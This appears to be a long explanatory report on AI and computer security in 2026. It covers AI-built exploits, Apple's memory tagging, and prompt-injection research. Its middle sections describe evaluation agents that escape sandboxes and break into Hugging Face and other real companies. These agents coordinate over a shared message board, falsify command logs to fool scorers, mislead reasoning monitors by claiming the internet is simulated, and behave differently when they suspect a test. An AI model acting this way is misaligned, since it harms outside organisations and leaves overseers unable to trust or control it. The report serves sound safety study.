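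In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser. Opening a single file let the attack escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39 percent, up from 17 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

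### A simulated company network

In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

The Institute's newer test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network whose security design had been reviewed. Its builders planted no route in, so a model has to find its own. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent,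 which would still be a very large change since April.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. But an error in the setup gave the model a head start. No security team was watching the network, so the test measured how well the network resisted an attacker but not whether defenders would have noticed and stopped one.

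The Institute also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. In public use, an attacker has to get past those safeguards first, so hardening a model helps protect the software that attackers would use it against. On OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests Astra didn't refuse still leave openings for an attacker who can keep trying.

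### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

The clearest test of a modern mitigation against AI-assisted attackers involved a memory-tagging system that Apple had spent five years building. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) explains that when a program reserves a block of memory, the system gives the block a secret tag. The processor checks every request to access the block and stops the program if the request doesn't carry the same tag.

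In the image parser with room for 100 numbers, the neighbouring block has a different tag, so the processor stops the program from writing the 101st number. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, which stops most use-after-free attacks because the old pointer carries the old tag. There are 16 possible tags, so a blind guess is right about once in 16 tries, and a wrong guess crashes the program.

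Arm, which designs the processor architecture that Apple uses, published the first specification for memory tagging in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple considered it too weak to use against attackers. It could be set to report errors late, which left time for an attack, and it did not check access to untagged memory such as a program's global variables. Researchers had also shown that attackers could learn the tags on Google's Pixel phones by exploiting the way the processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed, as Spectre does.

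Apple worked with Arm on a stronger memory-tagging specification, which appeared in 2022. Apple designed its chips so that tag values could not affect speculative execution, and made every tag check immediate. To limit overhead, it combined tagging with software that groups memory by type, and used tags only for the smaller blocks that the software could not protect alone. The combined protection is always on in the iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air, where it covers the kernel and more than 70 processes.

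Apple's goal was to make exploits "immensely more expensive" for the companies that sell spyware to governments, and it did not claim to have made them impossible. Its own attack team spent 2020 to 2025 trying to defeat the system. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that real attackers had used, including by substituting new bugs, but could not get any of them to work. Apple acknowledged that the system does not catch an overrun that stays within a single block, because the whole block has one tag, but it described such bugs as extremely rare.

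In May 2026 the security company Calif reported an exploit that worked on a Mac with this protection switched on in the kernel. Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit used two flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the computer. It corrupted only data, and control-flow integrity doesn't stop that kind of attack either.

The attacker in this case already had an account on the Mac. A spyware company attacking an iPhone would first have to get in from outside, so Calif's exploit doesn't contradict Apple's results on the older chains. But it suggests that the protection hinders attackers less than one might expect after five years of engineering.

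Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit. According to Calif, the model found the bugs quickly because they were of familiar kinds, but getting past a new mitigation was harder for the model alone and needed human experts. Attackers therefore still needed scarce expertise to get past the mitigation, but much less of it. Apple has since fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) count 38 vulnerabilities that Calif reported to Apple between March and late July.

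### Firefox and the stock of bugs

Defenders were also using these models. Anthropic had already sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, all genuine. After Mozilla got Mythos Preview, it recorded more security bugs in April 2026 than in the previous 15 months combined, according to the *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, which lists Mozilla's own account of the work.

It is less clear how many Firefox bugs an attacker could really have used. The most widely repeated figure is that Mythos Preview produced working Firefox exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. This counts successful attempts, and several can use the same flaw. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws earlier, and Mozilla had already fixed them. The test also ran without the browser's process sandbox, so none of the 181 exploits would have been enough on its own to take over a user's computer.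 The sceptical blog post *Claude Mythos "Zero-Days"* stresses these conditions.

They don't undermine the comparison between the two models, because both faced the same task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploiting flaws, though its lead in finding them was smaller. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* notes that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

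Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports, but that Anthropic did not publish how often the model's unfiltered output flagged correct code as vulnerable. False alarms use up the developer time that AI was supposed to save.

Still, maintainers are fixing bugs at record rates. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If bugs are sparse enough, defenders could fix most of them. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, mainly because defenders can use models to remove bugs from new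 code before releasing it.

The earlier example of a program with 900 memory bugs shows why checking new code matters so much. The table below uses invented rates. In the first column, developers fix a third of the bugs each year and new code adds 300. In the second, AI helps them fix two thirds. In the third, they also check new code before release, so it adds only 100.

| Year | A third fixed, 300 added | Two thirds fixed, 300 added | Two thirds fixed, 100 added |
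|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 1 | 900 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 900 | 500 | 233 |
| 3 | 900 | 467 | 178 |
| 5 | 900 | 452 | 153 |

Fixing bugs faster halves their number and then achieves little more, because new code adds bugs as developers remove old ones. Fixes also help only the people who install them. Schneier and Lie worry about medical devices, industrial control systems and other specialised software. Models know this software less well, and few of the first organisations with access to Mythos Preview maintained it. An attacker who knows such a system well could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

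The expected rise in attacks came after the rise in fixes. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record patching without a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Most organisations were therefore in more danger from known bugs they had not patched than from unknown ones.

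### Lessons that depended on scarce labour

Several conclusions from the history of software security depended on skilled attackers being few and slow. One was that users had some time to install a fix, because attackers exploited few of the fixed flaws within the first month. But when Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

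This changes both sides of Rescorla's inequality. In the earlier example, disclosure was worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery exceeded two thirds. If faster exploitation of published fixes doubles the public damage and leaves the secret damage unchanged, that threshold rises to 80 percent. But the chance of rediscovery also rises, because many people can run the same model on the same code. RAND's figure of 5.7 percent a year reflects searches by humans and is probably now much too low for widely used software. Faster patching helps in either case because it reduces the public damage.

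Stacked defences were also valuable partly because few attackers had the skills to break every layer. A model that can exploit a browser's rendering engine and escape the browser's sandbox gives both skills to everyone who can use it. Layers that share no code are still worth having, but developers can no longer assume that an attacker will lack the expertise to break one of them.

The high price of exploits had also protected ordinary people, because attackers saved exploits for valuable targets. If an exploit costs a few thousand dollars, criminals can afford to use it widely and risk having it discovered and patched. In *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing*, the consultancy TrustedSec expects defenders to adapt as they have to earlier changes. But defenders had years to adapt to return-oriented programming, and only five months passed between Mythos Preview and Astra.

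The need for human labour also limited the strongest defences, such as seL4-style proofs and rewriting old code in safe languages. Carlini and colleagues recommend using models to speed up migration away from old systems. If models can also write proofs about large programs with little human labour, defenders could get guarantees that used to be practical only for a small kernel.

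## AI agents that broke out of test environments, 2026

A sandbox usually has to contain a program that an outsider has taken over. In 2026, AI agents attacked real companies' systems with no outsider directing them, while trying to complete cybersecurity exercises that their developers had set as tests. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four more cases.

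### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI ran each test agent in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files and tools. The agents had no direct internet connection, but many of their tasks required them to install software. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company therefore gave them access to Artifactory, a commercial package service that it ran on its own network, so that they could get software without contacting public sites themselves.

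All the agents shared Artifactory, a service that could reach the internet when they could not, and they used it both to get online and to communicate with each other. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, so permission to install packages was enough for agents to leave each other messages. Reaching the internet was harder because the agents had to exploit flaws in the service, several of which were new even to the company that makes it.

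The first warnings came two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes on the service asking each other for missing files | None reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed some of the activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Staff traced an alert to the test but advised that it need not stop |
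| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | None |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | Stopped the test after an alert |

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. OpenAI connected the break-in with its agents on 20 July, while investigating the alert about its own systems, and told Hugging Face that day. By then the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they had obtained credentials belonging to one of the company's security monitoring tools.

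### Impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 patched flaws. For each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. In OpenAI's own testing, there were 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and some of them are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks mentioned on the agents' message board.

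METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They had already worked out how to generate the proof for any task, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says they were searching for solutions online. METR's researchers had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so the motive is not settled.

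Most of the attack came from one model, a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. In training, it had sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. For example, one agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time, but the site had no option for setting it. The agent gained full control of its machine and used that to change the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run.

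### Repairs

OpenAI cut off outbound connections from the test environment and then removed Artifactory from it. In the new design, risky code runs in separate virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls. High-risk tests get no internet access, even through another service, except for a restricted web cache that some tasks need. OpenAI is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in these barriers.

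OpenAI has extended its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It estimates that the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But in June, response staff received an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the June mistake more directly than better detection would.

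Monitoring also requires accurate records, and some agents tried to falsify the record of their own commands to deceive the scorer. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth case in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

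In September Anthropic published a longer assessment. All four incidents took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company with a similar name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed this was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found no way to end its task.

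In the third case, an internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether what it had found was real. It concluded it was inside a sealed copy of the internet and broke into several neighbouring systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic reran the model from that point many times, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the runs.

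Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that inspect new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a real company's database.

Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. To test how reasonable this was, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies classified 79 percent of it as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic's first report had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models said they thought their targets were simulated.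 The September assessment withdrew that conclusion.

In further reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not clearly change its actions. Telling it plainly that the system was real and on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Reminding it which systems were in scope stopped it 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time if three turns had passed. An instruction given at the start of a thousand-action task may therefore have little effect by the end.

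Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that check actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. OpenAI's expanded monitoring examines both reasoning and actions, which should make it harder to mislead in this way.

### Which layer failed

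At OpenAI, the agents broke through a barrier, while at Anthropic the barrier was missing by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that in a third case, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, as it normally did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

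Proper isolation would have prevented the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Anthropic says of its own. But the developers also needed the models to behave acceptably when isolation failed, and the models did not. Incident reports overstate how often this happens, because a model that finds an open connection and ignores it causes no incident. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, out of about 141,000 in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. Most of the models in those runs may never have found a connection, so the British figure is probably a better guide to how Mythos 5 behaved when it had one.

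Several of the incidents also began with a task that the agent could not complete. Developers can address this without changing the sandbox or the model, by giving the agent a permitted way to abandon a broken task. When Anthropic reran its research model with this option, the model took it every time within four turns of its target shutting down. When Anthropic offered the option after the model had begun debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

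### Can a sandbox hold a capable model?

The OpenAI incident strengthened an old objection to containment, that a capable enough agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI's environment had not fully applied three established principles:

- **Complete mediation.** OpenAI blocked direct connections, but the package service could make unauthorised requests to the internet on an agent's behalf.
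- **Secure information flow.** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could all write to the same storage.
- **Least privilege.** Access intended for fetching packages also let agents contact arbitrary sites.

This explains the failure well, and none of the three principles is new. But it is weaker evidence that the next sandbox will hold. OpenAI repaired the service in early July, and agents reached the internet again less than two days after it came back online. That looks like penetrate and patch, with the agents as the attackers. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely, but Artifactory is a large general-purpose product, and it became part of the trusted computing base as soon as the network restrictions depended on it. The paper concedes that containment is difficult to build and check when it relies on services like this.

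Some of the barriers worked. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from reaching the internet after it had gained full control of the machine hosting its sandbox. The agent got out only through Artifactory, the kind of shared component that undoes the benefit of separate layers. On 19 July, agents took over another machine by exploiting a Linux flaw that was already public, so part of the problem was inadequate patching.

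The evidence is therefore against sandboxes that depend on large shared services, but it doesn't show whether a small, carefully checked sandbox could contain a model. To test that, researchers would have to give a model like OpenAI's prototype plenty of time inside one, with an impossible task and no permission to give up.

### Making models less likely to try

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It also ran the models without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools) from its products.

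After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models attack infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the product harness and system prompt could reduce the rate more than 100-fold compared with the simpler setup used for research. This is only indirect evidence for model hardening, because the comparison changed the instructions and software around the model, not its training, though the instructions rely on the model having learned to follow them.

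A 100-fold reduction may still not be enough when a company runs very large numbers of agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands in these experiments. Suppose that 1 percent of agents would attack outside systems in the research setup and 0.01 percent with the product's harness and prompt. (These rates are invented.) Among 20,000 agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 200 to two. If the agents act independently, the chance of at least one attacker is still

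1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>20,000</sup> = 0.86, or 86 percent

Two attackers are much less dangerous than 200, though, especially when agents cooperate. In July, agents shared credentials and techniques that others could use immediately, and some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group.

Anthropic has measured a similar tendency by putting models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November.

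Newer models appear to have improved mostly in what they do once they are outside a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives an agent a routine task in a leaky sandbox, with something useful just outside it. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier ones. Simple deployment measures, such as describing the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96 percent. A cut that large would reduce a rate of one third to a little over 1 percent.

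These results depend on models behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Mythos 5.2 stated that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real behaviour harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic saw signs of the second effect when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models misbehaved in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

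### A defence without a software equivalent

Software security has no close equivalent to training an agent not to try to escape. An image decoder has no tendency to escape that its developer could train away. If an attacker takes it over, the aim is the attacker's, and the developer can't retrain the attacker. The threat of prison may discourage some attackers, but in the software itself, defenders could only make a takeover harder or limit what it gave access to.

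When the attacker is the model, its developer has some influence, through training, over what it tries to do. Training that only partly works still helps containment, because a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw is safer if fewer agents look for one. The benefit disappears if someone hijacks the agent and gives it a different aim, so this training can't replace defences against prompt injection.

Training can also strengthen a model's tendency to escape, because a model trained in a leaky sandbox can learn to look for leaks, which an image decoder running in one does not. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack had been in training while agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to the internet. After OpenAI closed the original routes, agents running on that model found a new way to leave messages and built another board.

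## Where the comparison with software holds and where it fails

The history of software security suggests a simple argument for spending less on hardening models and more on containing them:

1. Attackers adapt to any defence that leaves the underlying flaw in place.
2. Language models have an underlying flaw that hardening leaves in place.
3. Containment limits the harm whatever the flaw.
4. Developers should therefore move effort from hardening to containment.

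Each of the three premises is partly true. Even if they were entirely true, they wouldn't establish the conclusion without a comparison of how much work each defence takes. A defence that helps against every flaw may still do less good per month of work than one that helps against a single common flaw.

### Six lessons from computer security

In January 2025, Williams-King and colleagues published the fullest comparison so far between the two fields. They matched six problems in computing with problems in AI and drew a lesson from each.

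| Problem in computing | Counterpart in AI | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | Prompt injection | Defenders can't win while code and data have no clear boundary |
| The search for unknown flaws | The search for jailbreaks | Defenders fall behind if attacks cost much less than defences |
| Internet routing, designed without security | Safety training added to an existing model | Security added late leaves gaps |
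| Networks that announce false routes | Models that earn rewards in unintended ways | Someone has to verify the results |
| Malware that behaves well while analysts watch | Models that behave well only in tests | Good test results may not carry over to real use |
| Spacecraft software | Very capable AI | Catastrophic risks call for mathematical guarantees |

In internet routing, each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. A dishonest operator can announce a short route that doesn't exist and attract other people's traffic, much as a model can earn a reward without doing the task.

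Very reliable software is expensive. NASA spent about $30 million a year on the 400,000 lines of software for a spacecraft to reach 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or about four bugs in total. At the rate the paper gives for ordinary professional code, the same software would have 6,000 to 20,000 bugs.

Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until defences became more principled. So far they have been half right. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks, but the newer of the two systems it compared took an expert far longer to break, although nobody had redesigned the underlying technology. They are also too pessimistic about software when they say that no effective defence against memory corruption has withstood attackers' scrutiny. Attackers bypassed the mitigations, but the number of Microsoft flaws they were known to exploit still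 fell.

The paper doubts that anyone can keep a capable AI in a box, and it recommends designing models for security from the start. In one proposal, the model must supply a mathematical proof that an action is harmless, and a simple program checks the proof. A valid proof stays valid however intelligent the model is. But it is hard to state what to prove, because "harmless" depends on human intentions that nobody can yet formalize. Another proposal requires only an estimated limit on the probability of harm.

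A program that checks proofs before allowing actions would work much like a reference monitor, so some of these redesigns would include containment. The model would supply the proof for each action it requests.

### Flaws that nobody is trying to exploit

The claim that attackers adapt assumes an attacker exists. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made this point in 2023 in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* sets out the view Pope opposed, that people who build AI smarter than themselves should think like security engineers because such a system may get around their designs in ways they did not foresee.

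Pope's essay, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from other fields to be reliable. It also argues that a security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it. The essay says a training method that gives a model good values 99 percent of the time doesn't lose effectiveness this way, because training involves no adversary trying to defeat it.

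Pope accepts that users attack models after release, and that a badly misaligned model would itself become an adversary. He wants developers to avoid creating such a model, and thinks a defence that could withstand one is probably impossible. He also thinks a model can have good values without resisting every attack. Enough pain or hunger could make any person behave badly, but people try to avoid such situations, and a model could learn to do the same.

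For a model's own tendencies, this is a good argument for hardening, because improvements from training can last. But training can also create a problem without any adversary, because it strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded. The OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face had earned some of its rewards by getting around obstacles. Pope advises against rewarding bad actions, but admits that this advice is hard to follow.

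Pope's figure leaves a 1 percent chance that the method fails to produce a model with good values. Every copy of a model has the same values, so a failure would affect all of them. Containment is useful insurance against that, even when the training method is very good.

### A flaw without a definition

Developers removed whole classes of software bugs only after someone had defined them precisely. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that attacks on language models lack such definitions. For image classifiers, researchers could state a narrow version of the problem in one line, for example that no change of up to 8/255 in each colour value should alter the label. To state the problem of jailbreaks as exactly, they would have to define a harmful answer and set some limit on what the attacker may do, and nobody has managed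 either.

Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. Attackers can also fool the judge. If a defence uses the same judge to filter its answers, it gets a perfect score because it has already removed every answer the judge would flag as harmful.

Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research could bring little progress, and suggest that scientists work on smaller, well-defined problems. They also report an opposing view that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, while a classifier has to label each picture correctly.

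Without a definition of harm, containment has an advantage over hardening when the harm is an action. Researchers can check whether an agent sent an email it had no permission to send, and a monitor can block that email without a definition of harm. When the harm is in the text itself, a monitor would need that definition too, so containment has no advantage.

### No line of code to repair

Apple fixed the flaw in ImageIO by improving one check. A model has no equivalent line of code to fix, and training it to refuse one request may change how it answers others. *Securing AI*, an early study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem, and that they can be expensive or make the system perform worse. CSET expected more of the responsibility for security to shift from vendors to users, and recommended mitigation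 over patching.

This difference favours containment, since an administrator can withdraw one of an agent's permissions without affecting how it uses the rest. But developers can also harden a system without changing the main model, by retraining a separate classifier when a new attack appears. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also update it for every user at once, whereas software vendors often have to wait for customers to install a fix, as Microsoft did with Code Red.

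### Building a boundary between instructions and data

According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a mature solution to prompt injection would let a model read untrusted text for information without letting that text change the model's goals, permissions or rules for using tools.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that current designs can't guarantee such a boundary. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The same word gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger. Suppose part of the model has to work out from its internal numbers whether a piece of text is trusted, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

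½ × (1 − *TV*)

Here *TV* is the total variation distance between the numbers for trusted and untrusted text. It is 0 if the two have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If *TV* is 0.9, even the best possible detector is wrong 5 percent of the time.

The next step in the proof is that untrusted text has to influence the model's output, because a model that ignored an email could not summarise it. The last step is that training covers only a limited number of the unlimited phrasings an attacker can choose from, so good behaviour on the phrasings used in training can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

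This rules out a guarantee based on training alone, which is less than the paper's word "impossible" suggests. It doesn't show that some attack will always succeed, or how often attacks will succeed. It also assumes that trusted and untrusted text still overlap after the model has processed them in context. Pant and colleagues' supporting measurements come from one small model, and their measure can't distinguish sets of numbers that overlap from sets that are merely close together. When they tried five injections on two models, both models resisted all five.

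The proof does not apply to systems that enforce the separation by other means, such as models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which outside software, like CaMeL's interpreter, decides what the model may do. The result therefore supports both containment and redesigning the model.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how the boundary fails in practice. Developers surround each piece of text with markers that give its source, such as the user or a tool. The researchers trained probes to recognise how these markers affect a model's internal activity. They used identical passages with different markers so that the probes could not rely on style.

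They then took messages that real users had written and marked them as tool output. If the markers determined how a model represents text, the probes should have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four models, the probes gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the text came from a user, and no more than 20 percent that it came from a tool. The models' internal activity reflected how the text sounded more than its markers.

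This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, injections succeeded 2 percent of the time when their internal representation looked least like a user's request, and 70 percent of the time when it looked most like one. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by memorising known attacks. They add that a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as an attack will also treat its own user's requests that way. The four models were medium-sized, so the largest ones may behave differently.

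One promising remedy uses the embedding to label each token as instruction or data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) groups the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). It leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The software decides which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so an attacker can't imitate an instruction's embedding by typing a marker. The model then needs some ordinary training to learn to use the difference.

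The researchers tested this on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. To measure separation, they put an unrelated command either among the instructions or in the data, and gave a high score to models that obeyed it only when it was among the instructions. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for ordinary versions of the same models. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one collection of injections, but only from 45 to 36 percent on another. Results on the second collection varied widely, with Qwen3 8B improving from 45.3 to 7.6 percent and Llama 2 7B getting slightly worse.

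The rotation seems to cause the improvement. The model followed injected commands almost twice as often when Zverev and colleagues gave them the embeddings of instructions instead of data. But the tests used fixed attacks and single exchanges, so they don't show how well the method would work against adaptive attackers.

In the model that the ASIDE paper analysed most closely, a simple classifier could tell instructions and data apart perfectly from the first layer, yet the model still sometimes followed injected commands. ASIDE gives the model a label that nobody can forge, but nothing forces the model to follow it, whereas the processor enforces non-executable memory.

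Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave some attacks possible, just as non-executable memory did not stop code-reuse attacks. If an assistant never follows instructions in an email, the email can still contain a false bank account number, which the assistant then uses to carry out its owner's real instructions.

For now, the missing boundary favours containment for any agent that reads untrusted text. It is also the best reason to keep working on the models themselves, as Williams-King and colleagues recommend. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of AI systems that screen job applications, considers specially trained models the strongest evidence that separation works, but notes that this approach requires the ability to train the model. A company that rents its model usually has to rely on filters and containment.

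### Harm in permitted output

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that developers were wrong to treat safety as a property of the model. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, compares making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer "that can't be used for bad things". A phishing email, for example, may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The text is harmless, and the danger is in the linked page, which the model is never shown. To avoid ever writing such an email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

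Hardening can't prevent this kind of misuse, because the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. A sandbox doesn't help either, since the user asked for text and received it. This is the clearest exception to the claim that containment limits harm regardless of the flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences where the harm would occur, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so models should refuse to produce them. The essay originally included another exception for sexual images of adults who had not consented. They later withdrew it, because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to make models refuse to produce any nude images, because this restricts users far less than refusing to write any emails.

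That comparison of trade-offs is more useful than the essay's title. Hardening makes sense when developers can refuse a whole category of requests without losing much legitimate use. The essay may well be right that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of not helping a bioterrorist. But developers can reduce the risk while losing much less legitimate use, as Anthropic did with its classifiers against weapons misuse.

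A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, says that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either in advance is unhelpful. The disagreement is fairly small. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think work on models is useless. They write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection.

### Hosted models and open weights

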